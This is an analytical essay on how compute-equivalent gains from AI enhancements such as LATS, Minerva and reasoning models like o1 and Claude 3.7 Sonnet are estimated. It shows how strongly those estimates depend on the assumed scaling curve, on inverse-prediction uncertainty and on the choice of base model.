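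The test conditions also favoured LATS. Zhou and colleagues allowed up to 50 attempts at each of 100 questions, and the test environment indicated whether the agent's answer was correct. When they gave ReAct 50 attempts too, it scored 38%. From that baseline, the rise is 33 points and the compute-equivalent gain at Davidson and colleagues' slope is about 160.

Davidson and colleagues also estimate the same agent's gain without extrapolating a line. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, GPT-3.5 with LATS solved 83.8% and GPT-4 with basic prompting solved 80.1%. They therefore report a gain of more than 10x, though this still relies on their guess at the two models' training compute.

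## How much does the answer depend on the assumed curve?

The extrapolated gains for Minerva and LATS depend on straight-line fits, but other curves can fit a handful of benchmark scores just as closely. To see how much the choice of curve matters, suppose a developer has three pretrained models from one family, trained with 1, 10 and 100 units of compute. They score 30%, 42% and 54% on a benchmark. An enhancement then raises the largest model's score to 78%. How many units would a pretrained model need to score 78%?

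If the score rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, each tenfold increase in compute adds 12 points. The enhancement added 24 points, as much as two tenfold increases would, so the compute-equivalent gain is 100.

A straight line can't hold everywhere, because it eventually passes 100%. Many researchers therefore use a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and levels off at both ends:

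P = L + (A − L) / (1 + e^−(a + b·log₁₀ C)).

P is the score and C the compute. L is the floor, the score of a model that knows nothing, and A is the ceiling, which no amount of compute can pass. The researcher usually assumes L and A and fits a and b to the data. Rearranging the formula makes this easy, because it turns the curve into a straight line:

ln((P − L)/(A − P)) = a + b·log₁₀ C.

With a floor of 0% and a ceiling of 100%, the three scores become −0.85, −0.32 and 0.16. The least-squares line through them rises by 0.504 for each tenfold increase in compute. The enhanced score becomes 1.27, which the line reaches at 10^2.18 times the largest model's compute, so the gain is about 150.

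The table repeats the calculation for other curves. The power law is P = kC^b, fitted by least squares to the logarithms of the scores. The slope is the number of points that a tenfold increase in compute would add at a score of 78%.

| Curve | Fitted scores (%) | Largest miss (points) | Slope at 78% | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 30.0, 42.0, 54.0 | 0.0 | 12 | 100 |
| Power law | 30.4, 40.8, 54.8 | 1.2 | 23 | 16 |
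| Logistic, floor 0%, ceiling 100% | 30.1, 41.7, 54.2 | 0.3 | 8.6 | 150 |
| Logistic, floor 25%, ceiling 100% | 30.5, 39.3, 55.9 | 2.7 | 17 | 14 |
| Logistic, floor 0%, ceiling 84% | 30.0, 42.0, 54.0 | 0.0 | 3.3 | 2,300 |
| Logistic, floor 0%, ceiling 80% | 29.9, 42.1, 53.9 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 54,000 |
| Logistic, floor 0%, ceiling 75% | 29.8, 42.3, 53.9 | 0.3 | none | none |

The gains range from 14 to 54,000, and the last curve gives no estimate because it never reaches 78%. Yet every curve passes within three points of every score. Davidson and colleagues' rule for extrapolation allows either a straight line or a power law if it fits well, and here the gains from those two curves differ by a factor of six.

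A sampling error of 3 points is typical. A model that answers half the questions correctly on a 280-question benchmark has a standard error of about that size, and most of the standard deviations Epoch AI lists for models' GPQA Diamond scores are between 2 and 4 points. Models that answer the same questions share part of this error, so comparisons between them are somewhat more precise, but scores this noisy still could not rule out any curve in the table.

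Choosing the curve that fits best doesn't help, because the straight line and the logistic curve with an 84% ceiling both pass exactly through all three scores but give gains of 100 and 2,300. A researcher who fitted the ceiling to the data would get 84%, but that estimate is very sensitive to small changes in the scores. If the largest pretrained model had scored 55% instead of 54%, the fitted ceiling would be 99% and the gain about 110. If it had scored 53%, the ceiling would be 74% and no gain could be calculated.

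The estimated gain also depends on the fitting method. For the curve with a 25% floor, least squares on the transformed scores gives a gain of 14, while least squares on the raw percentages gives about 24.

### Why small errors in score become large errors in compute

A researcher who extrapolates a gain reads the curve backwards, from a score to an amount of compute. On a steep curve, a small error in the score moves the answer slightly along the compute axis. On a shallow curve, the same error moves it a long way. For small errors,

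error in log₁₀(gain) ≈ error in score / slope of the curve at the enhanced score.

A logistic curve has slope b(P − L)(A − P)/(A − L), where A − P is the distance from the score to the ceiling. As the score approaches the ceiling, the slope shrinks to zero and the error in the gain grows without limit.

In the invented example, raising or lowering the enhanced score by one point puts the straight-line gain anywhere from about 83 to 121. On the logistic curve with an 80% ceiling, the same change puts the gain anywhere from about 11,000 to 730,000, because the enhanced score is only 2 points below the ceiling and each halving of that distance takes about 13 times as much compute.

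A curve's shape also affects its slope throughout the extrapolated range. The 25% floor gives a small gain because the smallest model, at 30%, is barely above that floor, so the rise to 54% looks like the start of a steep climb. A low ceiling implies that the largest model, at 54%, has already reached more than half of the highest score pretraining can achieve.

### Inverse prediction

Statisticians have long studied this kind of backwards reading, which they call inverse prediction, inverse estimation or calibration. It estimates the input that produced an observed response, whereas ordinary regression predicts a response from a known input. *A Statistical Perspective on Inverse and Inverse Regression Problems* (2017) gives examples such as estimating the amount of plutonium in a sample from the heat it gives off, and a family's income from its spending on housing.

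Greenwell and Schubert Kabban (2014) describe their software for such problems in *investr*, with an example from water testing. They fit a line to field-test readings from 32 water samples with known amounts of arsenic. When a new sample gives a reading of 3.0 micrograms per millilitre, they use the line to estimate that it contains 2.93, with a 90% confidence interval from 2.60 to 3.26.

When estimating a compute-equivalent gain, the pretrained models are the known samples, the enhanced score is the reading, and the logarithm of the matching compute is the unknown. The water testers had 32 known samples, while a researcher estimating a gain often has three, and the enhanced score lies outside the range of their scores.

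Blas Achic and Sandoval (2008), in *Heteroscedastic controlled calibration model applied to analytical chemistry*, give the usual approximation for the variance of such an estimate from a straight line. With x for log₁₀ of compute, and x₀ for the value to be estimated, it is

Var(x₀) ≈ (σ²/β²) × [1/m + 1/n + (x₀ − x̄)²/S].

Here σ is the standard error of one score, β is the slope, n is the number of pretrained models, and m is the number of measurements of the enhanced score. The average of the pretrained models' x values is x̄, and S is the sum of their squared distances from it.

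The term 1/m reflects error in the enhanced score, 1/n reflects error in the height of the line, and the last term reflects error in the slope. A slightly wrong slope has little effect near the middle of the data but a larger effect farther away, so the last term grows with the square of the distance from the middle.

In the invented example, the pretrained models have x values of 0, 1 and 2, so x̄ is 1 and S is 2. The straight line puts x₀ at 4. With one enhanced score, the three terms are 1, 0.33 and 4.5, and the last, the distance term, makes up 77% of the total. If σ is 3 points, the standard error of x₀ is 0.60, or a factor of 4 in compute. If the enhanced score were in the middle of the data, the standard error would be 0.29, or a factor of 1.9.

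This formula assumes that the researcher knows x exactly for each pretrained model. Chemists don't know x exactly, because preparing a standard solution introduces errors, and Blas Achic and Sandoval wrote their paper to address this. In one of their simulations, with five standards and an unknown near the edge of the standards' range, nominal 95% intervals that ignored these errors contained the true value only 51% of the time. Allowing for the errors raised this to 87%.

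The training compute of commercial models is much less certain than the concentration of a standard solution. Epoch AI's 90% interval for GPT-4's training compute runs from 8.2 × 10^24 to 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP, a factor of about five.

### Fieller's theorem and unbounded intervals

The estimate of x₀ is a ratio, because it divides a difference in scores by a slope. A ratio behaves badly when its denominator might be zero. The statistician Edgar Fieller worked out how to construct a confidence interval for the ratio of two normally distributed estimates, and his result applies directly to calibration. In the form that Greenwell and Schubert Kabban give, the ends of the interval are

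x₀ + [(x₀ − x̄)g ± (tσ/β)√((x₀ − x̄)²/S + (1 − g)(1/m + 1/n))] / (1 − g),

where g = t²σ²/(β²S). The multiplier t sets the confidence level and is 1.96 for 95% when σ is known.

The quantity g measures how uncertain the slope is. It is the square of the ratio of the slope's margin of error to the slope. When g is close to 0, the formula gives approximately the estimate plus or minus t standard errors. As g rises towards 1, the divisor 1 − g approaches 0 and the interval grows without limit. When g exceeds 1, the margin of error is larger than the slope, so the data are consistent with a flat line, on which no amount of compute raises the score.

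In the invented example with σ at 3 points, g is 0.12. The estimated gain is 100, with a 95% interval from about 12 to about 5,400. Simply adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives an interval of about 7 to 1,500. That interval is always symmetric on the log scale, so it doesn't reflect how quickly the gain grows if the true slope is a little shallower than the fitted one.

That calculation treats σ as known from the number of questions. Estimating σ from the scatter of three points around a line would leave only one degree of freedom. The multiplier t would then be 12.7 instead of 1.96, and with the same σ of 3 points, g would be about 5, so the interval would be unbounded.

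A shallow slope has the same effect. Suppose the pretrained models had scored 48%, 51% and 54%, with σ again known to be 3 points. The line rises by 3 points per tenfold increase and gives a gain of 10^8. But g is 1.9, and Fieller's formula gives two separate ranges for x₀. One contains every gain above about 370, and the other lies far below the data and corresponds to a baseline that slopes downwards. If the researcher is sure that scores rise with compute, only the first range remains. The gain then has a lower bound of about 370 and no upper bound, and even the lower bound depends on the line being straight.

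Von Luxburg and Franz (2007), in *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios*, explain these cases by plotting the denominator on the horizontal axis and the numerator on the vertical axis, with an ellipse around the estimated pair to show its uncertainty. Each possible ratio is the slope of a line through the origin, and the confidence set contains the slopes of all the lines that touch the ellipse. If the ellipse does not touch the vertical axis, where the denominator is zero, the set is a bounded interval. If it crosses that axis but misses the origin, the set splits into two unbounded pieces. If it covers the origin, the set contains every ratio.

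Von Luxburg and Franz cite proofs that any method that never returns an unbounded interval must, in some situations, fall arbitrarily far short of its stated confidence level. A researcher who always reports a finite interval for an extrapolated gain will therefore sometimes claim far more confidence than the data allow. The two authors note that practitioners still often avoid Fieller's method because its unbounded intervals look like a defect.

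The theorem also matters for published figures. The straight line gave a gain of 2,700 for Minerva with voting on the 272 OCWCourses questions. If each score has a standard error of 1.5 points, the 95% interval for that gain runs from about 100 to about 10^11.

For a curve with a ceiling, the interval is easier to see on a graph. Greenwell and Schubert Kabban describe drawing a horizontal line at the observed response and finding where it crosses the band of uncertainty around the fitted curve. On the logistic curve with an 80% ceiling, the lower edge of that band levels off at about 74% or below, so a horizontal line at 78% never crosses it and the interval for the gain has no upper limit. The lower limit is at most about 250, even though the point estimate is 54,000. The interval has no upper limit whenever the enhanced score lies within about two standard errors of the assumed ceiling.

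Each of these intervals describes uncertainty around one assumed curve. The straight line's interval of 12 to 5,400 excludes the gain of 54,000 from the 80% ceiling, and it can't account for the possibility that the ceiling is 75%. Only evidence about the shape of the curve can show which assumption is right.

### What could justify one curve over another

Some of the evidence comes from the benchmark itself. On multiple-choice questions with four options, a model that guesses scores 25%, so a floor of 25% is a sensible assumption. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) instead measures the floor by training ten very small models and treating their average score as the result of guessing. It then rescales scores so that this average becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1. Benchmarks that require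 a written answer need no such correction.

Some models score below the floor. Mistral 7B scores 14% on GPQA Diamond, and Epoch AI explains that some models do worse than chance because they misunderstand the question format. Including such models distorts the fit at the bottom of the curve. Krajewski and colleagues leave out any run that scores less than 5 points above chance, because low scores vary too much. In the invented example with a 25% floor, the 30% model is exactly 5 points above chance, so it would just be included.

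Mistakes in the answer key can justify a ceiling below 100%. If 10% of a benchmark's questions are ambiguous or have the wrong answer marked as correct, even a perfect model will score about 90%. Krajewski and colleagues assume a ceiling of 100% in their main analysis and offer a version with a lower ceiling for benchmarks with known errors. Researchers can estimate this ceiling by checking the questions, without looking at any model's score.

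A ceiling caused by label errors applies to enhanced models as well. In the invented example, the enhanced model scored 78%, so label errors cannot plausibly hold every model to 75%. A researcher who assumes a 75% ceiling for pretrained models must therefore believe that the enhancement supplies something that more pretraining would not. Counting the benchmark's bad questions can't support this stronger claim.

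Researchers can also estimate the ceiling from the curve, but only once the scores have begun to level off. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fits a logistic curve with a free ceiling to the improvement from reinforcement learning. It does this only for its smallest models, with 20 million parameters, because no other runs had started to flatten. It estimates that larger models would need about ten times as much reinforcement-learning compute per run to reveal a ceiling.

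The appendix to *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026) compares a power law, which keeps rising, with a curve that saturates, as models of how many steps ahead an LLM learns to look. For an LLM at about 57% of its fitted ceiling, the errors of the two curves overlapped. The curves became easier to tell apart as LLMs approached their ceilings. In the invented example, the largest pretrained model is at 54% of its ceiling if the ceiling is 100%, and at 68% if the ceiling is 80%.

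*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) uses an S-shaped curve in log compute mainly because it gave more stable fits than a power law. Stable fits are useful for comparing runs, but they aren't evidence that the curve's ceiling is in the right place. The finding is also about compute spent on reinforcement learning, where runs may level off sooner than in pretraining.

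Prediction error falls smoothly during pretraining, as the Chinchilla law describes, so it is another possible guide. One approach is to forecast that error from compute, then fit a second curve from error to benchmark score. Meta did this for Llama 3, using the error on the correct answer to each multiple-choice question. Krajewski and colleagues object that mistakes in the first step carry into the second.

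They propose a shortcut modelled on the same laws. They assume that the negative logarithm of the score, rather than the score itself, falls as a power of compute:

−ln P = K / C^α.

Under this formula, P always rises towards 100% along an S-shaped path, and the constants K and α depend on the benchmark. For the invented scores, −ln P is 1.20, 0.87 and 0.62, so it falls by about 28% with each tenfold increase in compute. The enhanced model's score corresponds to 0.25, which gives a gain of about 520. Adding a 25% guessing floor lowers the gain to about 75. Even if this formula is the right starting point, the researcher still has to choose the floor.

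The best test of a curve is how well it predicts the scores of larger models left out of the fit. Krajewski and colleagues fitted their law to models trained with up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP, then predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. They compared this law with a more flexible curve that can bend at one point. Across twelve benchmarks, the average error was 2.0 points for the simple law and 2.5 for the flexible curve, and each was more accurate on six. The errors were larger on GSM8K, at 5.6 and 8.1 points respectively.

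These are good predictions for planning a somewhat larger run. But two curves that predict about equally well at 6.7 times the compute may still give different predictions at a hundred times, which is how far the straight line extends in the invented example.

A forecast can fail even over a tenfold increase in compute. In *Hinted Scaling Laws* (Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026), an S-shaped curve fitted to pretrained Delphi models with up to 10^22 FLOP predicted that a model with 10^23 FLOP would score about 14% on GSM8K, but it scored 25.9%. A curve that underestimates the improvement from added compute overstates how much compute a pretrained model would need to match the enhanced model, which inflates the compute-equivalent gain.

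The smaller models scored close to zero, leaving little trend to extend. Van Adrichem and colleagues therefore made the benchmark easier in steps, for example by putting part of a worked solution in the prompt or letting a stronger model influence each word of the answer. They fitted one S-shaped curve to compute and the amount of help together. When they used help from the stronger model and fitted only models with up to 10^20 FLOP, they predicted the 10^23 FLOP model's score to within 3 points. Across several model families and three benchmarks, the median error of their forecasts was 4.3 points, compared with 21 points for ordinary curves.

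This gives a researcher many more scores for determining the curve's shape, without training a larger model. But the fitted law assumes that the same ceiling applies at every level of help. If pretrained models score high when given most of the solution, the law assumes that with enough compute they would score as high without it.

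## Where do the estimates for reasoning models come from?

The main public estimate of the gain from reasoning training comes from a study by Anson Ho and Arden Berg, published by Epoch AI in August 2025. They estimated a gain of about 9x for o1 on GPQA, and about 10x across the reasoning models and benchmarks they examined. A simpler calculation, using a trend from another Epoch AI chart, gives a gain of more than 100x for o1 on the same benchmark. Both o1 figures come from extrapolating a curve beyond the scores of the plain models, and the two curves have very different slopes.

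### The August 2025 study

Ho and Berg fitted their S-shaped curve to plain models from a single developer, mainly OpenAI's GPT series, and paired each reasoning model with the plain model it was probably built on.

They used GPQA Diamond, MATH Level 5 and Epoch AI's *OTIS Mock AIME 2024-2025*, the three benchmarks for which they had the most data. The last is a set of 45 problems that students in an olympiad training programme wrote to imitate the AIME. These problems are harder than those in MATH Level 5. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so guessing adds almost nothing to a score.

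The OpenAI estimates compare GPT-4o, the plain model, with o1-preview (an early version of o1 released in September 2024), o1 at medium and high effort, and o3 at high effort. The effort setting controls how long the model thinks. On GPQA Diamond, o1 at high effort had a gain of about 9. No Mock AIME score was available for that setting.

They also paired Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version) with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They tested the newer model once without extended thinking and three times with it, at three different token limits. The gains were similar to those for OpenAI's models. Ho and Berg summarise all these results as a range from 1 to 100 with a central estimate of around 10. The range is the spread of the individual results rather than a confidence interval, so it doesn't include the uncertainty in each one.

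They couldn't do the same for other developers. Qwen, DeepSeek and Grok had too few data points for a good curve, Llama had no clear reasoning model, and Gemini had no compute estimates. DeepSeek's plain model, V3, also learned partly from the outputs of an early version of R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model, so V3 is not a clean example of a model without reasoning training.

### Which figures lie beyond the data

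Readers can use *simple-evals*, OpenAI's public collection of test code and results, to check which of the OpenAI gains are extrapolated. The table gives the percentage of questions each model answered correctly.

| Model | Type | GPQA Diamond | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | plain | 46.0 | 68.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | plain | 66.3 | 82.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | plain | 69.5 | 87.1 |
| o1-preview | reasoning | 73.3 | 85.5 |
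| o1 | reasoning | 75.7 | 96.4 |
| o3 at high effort | reasoning | 83.4 | 98.1 |

No plain OpenAI model matched o1 or o3 on either benchmark, so their gains, including the figure of 9, are extrapolated. The curve had to extend only about 6 points past the highest plain score to reach o1 if the fit included GPT-4.5, and further if it didn't.

The gains for o1-preview are near the edge of the range covered by pretrained models. On MATH it scored slightly below GPT-4.5, so its gain there is probably within that range, although Ho and Berg used only the harder Level 5 problems. On GPQA it scored 3.8 points above GPT-4.5 in OpenAI's table. But Epoch AI measured o1-preview at 70%, and OpenAI's release post for GPT-4.5 reported 71.4%, so it isn't clear which model is better on GPQA.

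OpenAI's table does not cover Mock AIME, but the real 2024 AIME is a reasonable guide. GPT-4.5 scored half as high as o1 on it and about 8 points below o1-preview. Ho and Berg also found that reasoning models scored far above the trend for plain models on Mock AIME, so all the gains on that benchmark are probably extrapolated.

The Claude gains are extrapolated too, unless the fit included a plain Claude model newer than the base. Among the Claude models Epoch AI had tested by October 2024, the new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest on GPQA Diamond (58%) and MATH Level 5 (53%). It is also the presumed base of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so any score above the base's is also above every earlier Claude model's.

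Adding other developers' models would not have solved the problem on GPQA. According to Epoch AI, o1 was the best model from any developer on GPQA Diamond when o3-mini led on MATH Level 5. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, a later plain model, scored 67% in Epoch AI's tests.

### How the gain becomes more than a hundredfold

The hundredfold figure comes from Epoch AI's trend across developers, in which GPQA Diamond scores rise by about 12 points for each tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, 24 points correspond to two tenfold increases, so a reasoning model that beats its base model by more than 24 points has a compute-equivalent gain of more than 100.

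In OpenAI's o1 post, o1 scored 26.7 points higher than GPT-4o, which gives a compute-equivalent gain of 10^(26.7/12), or about 170. The table repeats the calculation with other published scores for the same two models.

| Source of the scores | GPT-4o | o1 | Difference | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o1 post, one attempt per question | 50.6 | 77.3 | 26.7 | 170 |
| OpenAI's o1 post, most common of 64 answers | 56.1 | 78.0 | 21.9 | 67 |
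| *simple-evals*, GPT-4o from May 2024 | 49.9 | 75.7 | 25.8 | 140 |
| *simple-evals*, GPT-4o from August 2024 | 53.1 | 75.7 | 22.6 | 76 |
| *simple-evals*, GPT-4o from November 2024 | 46.0 | 75.7 | 29.7 | 300 |

All the scores come from OpenAI, yet the gain is above 100 in three rows and below 100 in two. Sampling error could account for much of this variation. Epoch AI puts the standard error of its GPQA scores at 2 to 3 points, so the difference between two models has a standard error of about 3.5 points. With a slope of 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, an error of 3.5 points changes the gain by a factor of about 2 in either direction.

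Scores from different testers can differ by more. Developers' own GPQA scores mostly match Epoch AI's, but Anthropic reported 65% for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI measured 55% and attributed the gap to differences in test settings. On this trend, a gap of ten points corresponds to a factor of nearly 7 in compute.

The improvement also varied widely between subjects. Accuracy on biology questions rose from 61.6% with GPT-4o to 69.2% with o1, while chemistry rose from 40.2% to 64.7% and physics from 59.5% to 92.8%. If the slope of 12 applied to each subject, the compute-equivalent gains would be about 4x, 110x and 600x, respectively. The slope probably differed between subjects, so these numbers are only illustrative, but most of the improvement behind the hundredfold figure clearly came from physics and chemistry.

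The trend gives smaller gains on mathematics than on GPQA Diamond. Epoch AI measured GPT-4o (the May 2024 version) at 48% on MATH Level 5 and o1-preview at 68%. At 17 points per tenfold increase in compute, the gain is about 15-fold. On GPQA Diamond, Epoch AI measured the same two models at 49% and 70%, which gives a 56-fold gain.

The claimed gains imply very different amounts of training compute. Epoch AI's list of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP gives a low-precision estimate of 3.8 × 10^25 for GPT-4o. With a gain of 9, a plain model would need about 3.4 × 10^26 FLOP to match the enhanced one, which is less than xAI used for Grok 4. With a gain of 170, it would need 6.4 × 10^27 FLOP, about 13 times as much as Grok 4, which approaches the scale of the "purely fictional" runs that Ho and Berg warn about.

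### Why the two methods disagree

An improvement of 26.7 points would correspond to a compute-equivalent gain of only 9 if scores rose by an average of 28 points for each tenfold increase in compute between GPT-4o and o1. That is more than twice the slope of Epoch AI's trend.

Part of the difference comes from the shape of the curve. An S-shaped curve that rises from 25%, the score expected from guessing, to 100% is steepest at 62.5%, which is between the scores of GPT-4o and o1. Most of the plain models on the chart score lower, where the curve is shallower. If the curve has a slope of 12 points at a score of 40%, o1's gain is about 31, compared with 170 for the straight line.

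The choice of models probably explains much of the rest. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI's score on GPQA Diamond rose from 33% to 49% in Epoch AI's tests, while the estimated compute rose by a factor of only 1.8, a slope of about 60 points per tenfold increase in compute. OpenAI surely improved its data and methods in the 11 months between the two versions that Epoch AI tested. A curve drawn through its models includes the effect of those improvements as well as that of compute, so the curve is too steep and the estimated gain is too small. Ho and Berg acknowledge this risk of underestimating the gain.

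GPT-4.1 mini shows more clearly how much the plain models improved. It scored 65.0% on GPQA in OpenAI's table. GPT-4o mini had scored 40.2% nine months earlier, and no full-sized GPT-4o version had scored above 53.1%.

Progress in methods can also bias the trend across developers in the other direction. Efficient newer models at the low end of the compute range flatten the line, which inflates the estimated gain. For example, DeepSeek-V2, from May 2024, scored 42% with about 10^24 FLOP, while the June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 33% with about 20 times as much.

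The slope can greatly affect the estimated gain. In Epoch AI's table of models released up to October 2024, 14 have a GPQA score and a compute estimate of at least 10^24 FLOP. A least-squares line through those 14 rises by only about 4 points per tenfold increase in compute, or about 9 without the two DeepSeek models. With those slopes, o1's improvement of 26.7 points would be equivalent to multiplying compute by several million or by about 900, respectively. Epoch AI's slope of 12 describes a later set of models, and I would not treat it as a constant.

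The version of GPT-4o matters much more for the trend calculation than for Ho and Berg's. The trend calculation starts from GPT-4o's score, so the gain ranges from 76 to 300 depending on which of OpenAI's three versions is used. Ho and Berg divide by GPT-4o's compute, so its score affects their answer only as one of the points on the curve. They compare scores using the November 2024 version, the weakest of the three on both benchmarks in OpenAI's table. OpenAI released it two months after o1-preview, so o1-preview can't have been built on it, though all three GPT-4o versions probably share the same pretraining.

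Compute estimates are the remaining cause. OpenAI hasn't published the training compute of any of these models, and estimates for GPT-4.5 vary widely. Epoch AI's list gives 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, about three times its figure for GPT-4. tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, puts it at ten times GPT-4's. Elsewhere, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. At a typical 30% utilisation, even the low figures give about 9 × 10^25 FLOP, and the high ones give more than 4 × 10^26.

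The estimated gain for o1 depends strongly on the compute estimate for GPT-4.5. A rough reconstruction fits an S-shaped curve, with a floor of 25% and a ceiling of 100%, to the GPQA scores of GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. With the compute figures in Epoch AI's list, o1's score of 75.7% corresponds to a gain of about 2. If GPT-4.5 used ten times as much compute as GPT-4, and the other figures stay the same, the gain is about 7.5. The reconstruction therefore comes close to the result of 9, but only with the larger compute estimate for GPT-4.5.

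A baseline curve could also be circular, because Epoch AI inferred the compute of at least one model on its list, Gemini 1.5 Pro, from its benchmark scores. A curve that included such a model would partly reproduce the relation between compute and scores that Epoch AI had assumed.

### Which model was the base?

Developers rarely say which base model they built a reasoning model on. Ho and Berg consider the pairing of GPT-4o with o3 the most speculative, because OpenAI may well have built o3 on GPT-4.1, which it released two days before o3.

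On Epoch AI's trend, the gain depends heavily on the choice of base model. With a GPQA score of 83.4%, o3 is 33.5 points above the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, which gives a gain of about 620. It is only 17.1 points above GPT-4.1, which reduces the gain to about 27. Ho and Berg's method is less sensitive to the base's score, but they would still have to divide by GPT-4.1's compute, for which Epoch AI has no numerical estimate.

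A reasoning model can also get some of its ability from a model other than its base. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Ho says there is some chance that OpenAI partly distilled o3 from GPT-4.5, meaning that it trained o3 on the larger model's outputs. Some of o3's ability would then come from GPT-4.5's pretraining, which the calculation leaves out, so the calculation would overstate the gain from reasoning training.

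For Claude, Ho and Berg assume that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with some reasoning training added. Their evidence is Anthropic's description of Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking as an "upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet". An upgrade could also include more pretraining or better data, and the estimated gain from reasoning training would then include the gains from those changes.

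Even with the right base model, it is hard to tell how much compute the reasoning training took, which makes it hard to check Ho and Berg's estimate that it added less than 20%. An Epoch AI article on the scaling of reasoning training estimates that DeepSeek-R1's reinforcement learning took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, around 20% of its base model's pretraining compute. The share was less than 1% for Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra and less than 0.01% for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, although both models also learned from the outputs of other reasoning models.

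OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much compute it used for o1's reasoning training, but it has said that o3 used ten times as much training compute as o1, which almost certainly refers to reasoning training. If o1 took the same 6 × 10^23 FLOP as R1, its reasoning training would have added 1.6% to Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4o's training compute, and o3's would have added 16%. Both are below 20%, but o3's is close, and o1 may have needed more compute than R1 because it is probably a larger model.

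### Why the authors still think the gain was large

Ho and Berg list most of these problems themselves. They describe parts of their method as "quite suspicious" and the estimates as highly uncertain. They had few data points, and the training data for some models may have included the benchmark questions. Reasoning models also think longer before they answer, so the gain does not come from training alone.

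The gains are also not always consistent across benchmarks. For OpenAI's models, the gain is larger on Mock AIME than on MATH Level 5, but for Claude it is smaller. With a limit of 64,000 thinking tokens, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain on Mock AIME was four times its gain on GPQA. Some of this variation may be real, but Mock AIME has only 45 problems, so each one is worth more than 2 points. Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on it, which averages out the randomness in a model's answers but not the effect of having so few problems.

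They nevertheless conclude that the estimates are fairly strong evidence of a very large improvement, at least on some benchmarks. They think it was plausibly larger than the gains from the Transformer or from mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. It seems about as large as the gains from many earlier post-training enhancements, but it applies to more tasks.

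The case for a large gain doesn't depend entirely on extrapolation. Epoch AI's trend implies that using 20% more compute for pretraining would add about 1 point on GPQA Diamond. OpenAI gained about 27 points with o1, probably for less than 20% more training compute. Any reasonable curve through the plain models would make that a large compute-equivalent gain, though the estimate could be 9 or 170 depending on the curve.

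Ho and Berg also looked at every benchmark in Epoch AI's collection with scores from both a reasoning model and its plain counterpart. There was essentially no improvement on about 10% of them, and scores rose by more than 5 points on most of the others. Reasoning models were little better than their plain counterparts at guessing where a photograph was taken or at writing fiction. On AidanBench, a test of creative open-ended answers, o1 and several other reasoning models beat GPT-4.5, although OpenAI probably trained GPT-4.5 with more compute.

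This is weaker evidence about useful work outside benchmarks, as the authors say. Benchmarks mostly consist of closed questions with easily checked answers, which is where reasoning training works best. The gain is 1 on a task where reasoning doesn't help, and below 1 if the reasoning model does worse. When OpenAI asked people to compare answers from o1-preview and GPT-4o, they strongly preferred o1-preview for data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not for some natural language tasks.

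### Estimates since 2025

When Ho returned to the subject in February 2026, Epoch AI's table of published estimates still listed the gain from early reasoning models as roughly 10, citing the 2025 study. Ho wrote that existing estimates of software progress don't fully capture improvements in post-training, because developers publish too little about the compute they use for it. Epoch AI's list of its work on AI software progress runs to September 2026 and includes no newer study of the gain from reasoning.

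Epoch AI has also measured the effect of reasoning models without a baseline curve. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI reports that since OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini in September 2024, the best score on the index has risen by 14 points per year, compared with 6 for plain models. Converting these rates into a compute-equivalent gain would again require a curve that relates the index to training compute.

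## Does thinking longer count as a gain in training compute?

A reasoning model can think for a few hundred tokens or for tens of thousands before it answers, and on mathematics and science benchmarks its score usually rises with the number. Its compute-equivalent gain therefore depends on thinking time. Write g(C, t) for the score of an enhanced model whose base took C FLOP to pretrain and which spends t tokens on each question. With f as the baseline curve,

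gain(C, t) = f⁻¹(g(C, t)) / C.

A single compute-equivalent gain, such as 10, applies to only one amount of thinking time, t. This problem existed before reasoning models, since most of Minerva's gain of 1,200,000 came from generating 256 answers to each question. It matters because a developer pays for pretraining once but pays for thinking time on every question.

### Splitting the gain for Claude 3.7 Sonnet

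Users can switch off Claude 3.7 Sonnet's extended thinking, which makes it possible to separate the effect of reasoning training from that of thinking for longer. Ho and Berg at Epoch AI divided each of their three gains with extended thinking by the corresponding gain without it. For example, if a gain were 9 with extended thinking and 3 without it, thinking time would contribute a factor of 3 and reasoning training the other factor of 3.

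They found that the two sources contributed roughly equally. Because their gains multiply, an even split of a total gain of 10 means about 3.2 from each.

The base model's compute cancels out in the division, so the factor for thinking time doesn't depend on which model Anthropic started from. It does depend on the baseline curve, and the scores with extended thinking are furthest beyond those of the plain models. The factor for reasoning training also includes the effect of anything else Anthropic changed between the two models.

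The calculation also treats Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking off as if it thought no longer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But it wrote 2 to 3 times as many tokens in Epoch AI's benchmark runs, and turning on extended thinking multiplied that by another 10 to 20. Some of the half that Ho and Berg credit to training must therefore come from longer answers, a problem they mention but don't correct for.

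### Comparing the models at equal tokens

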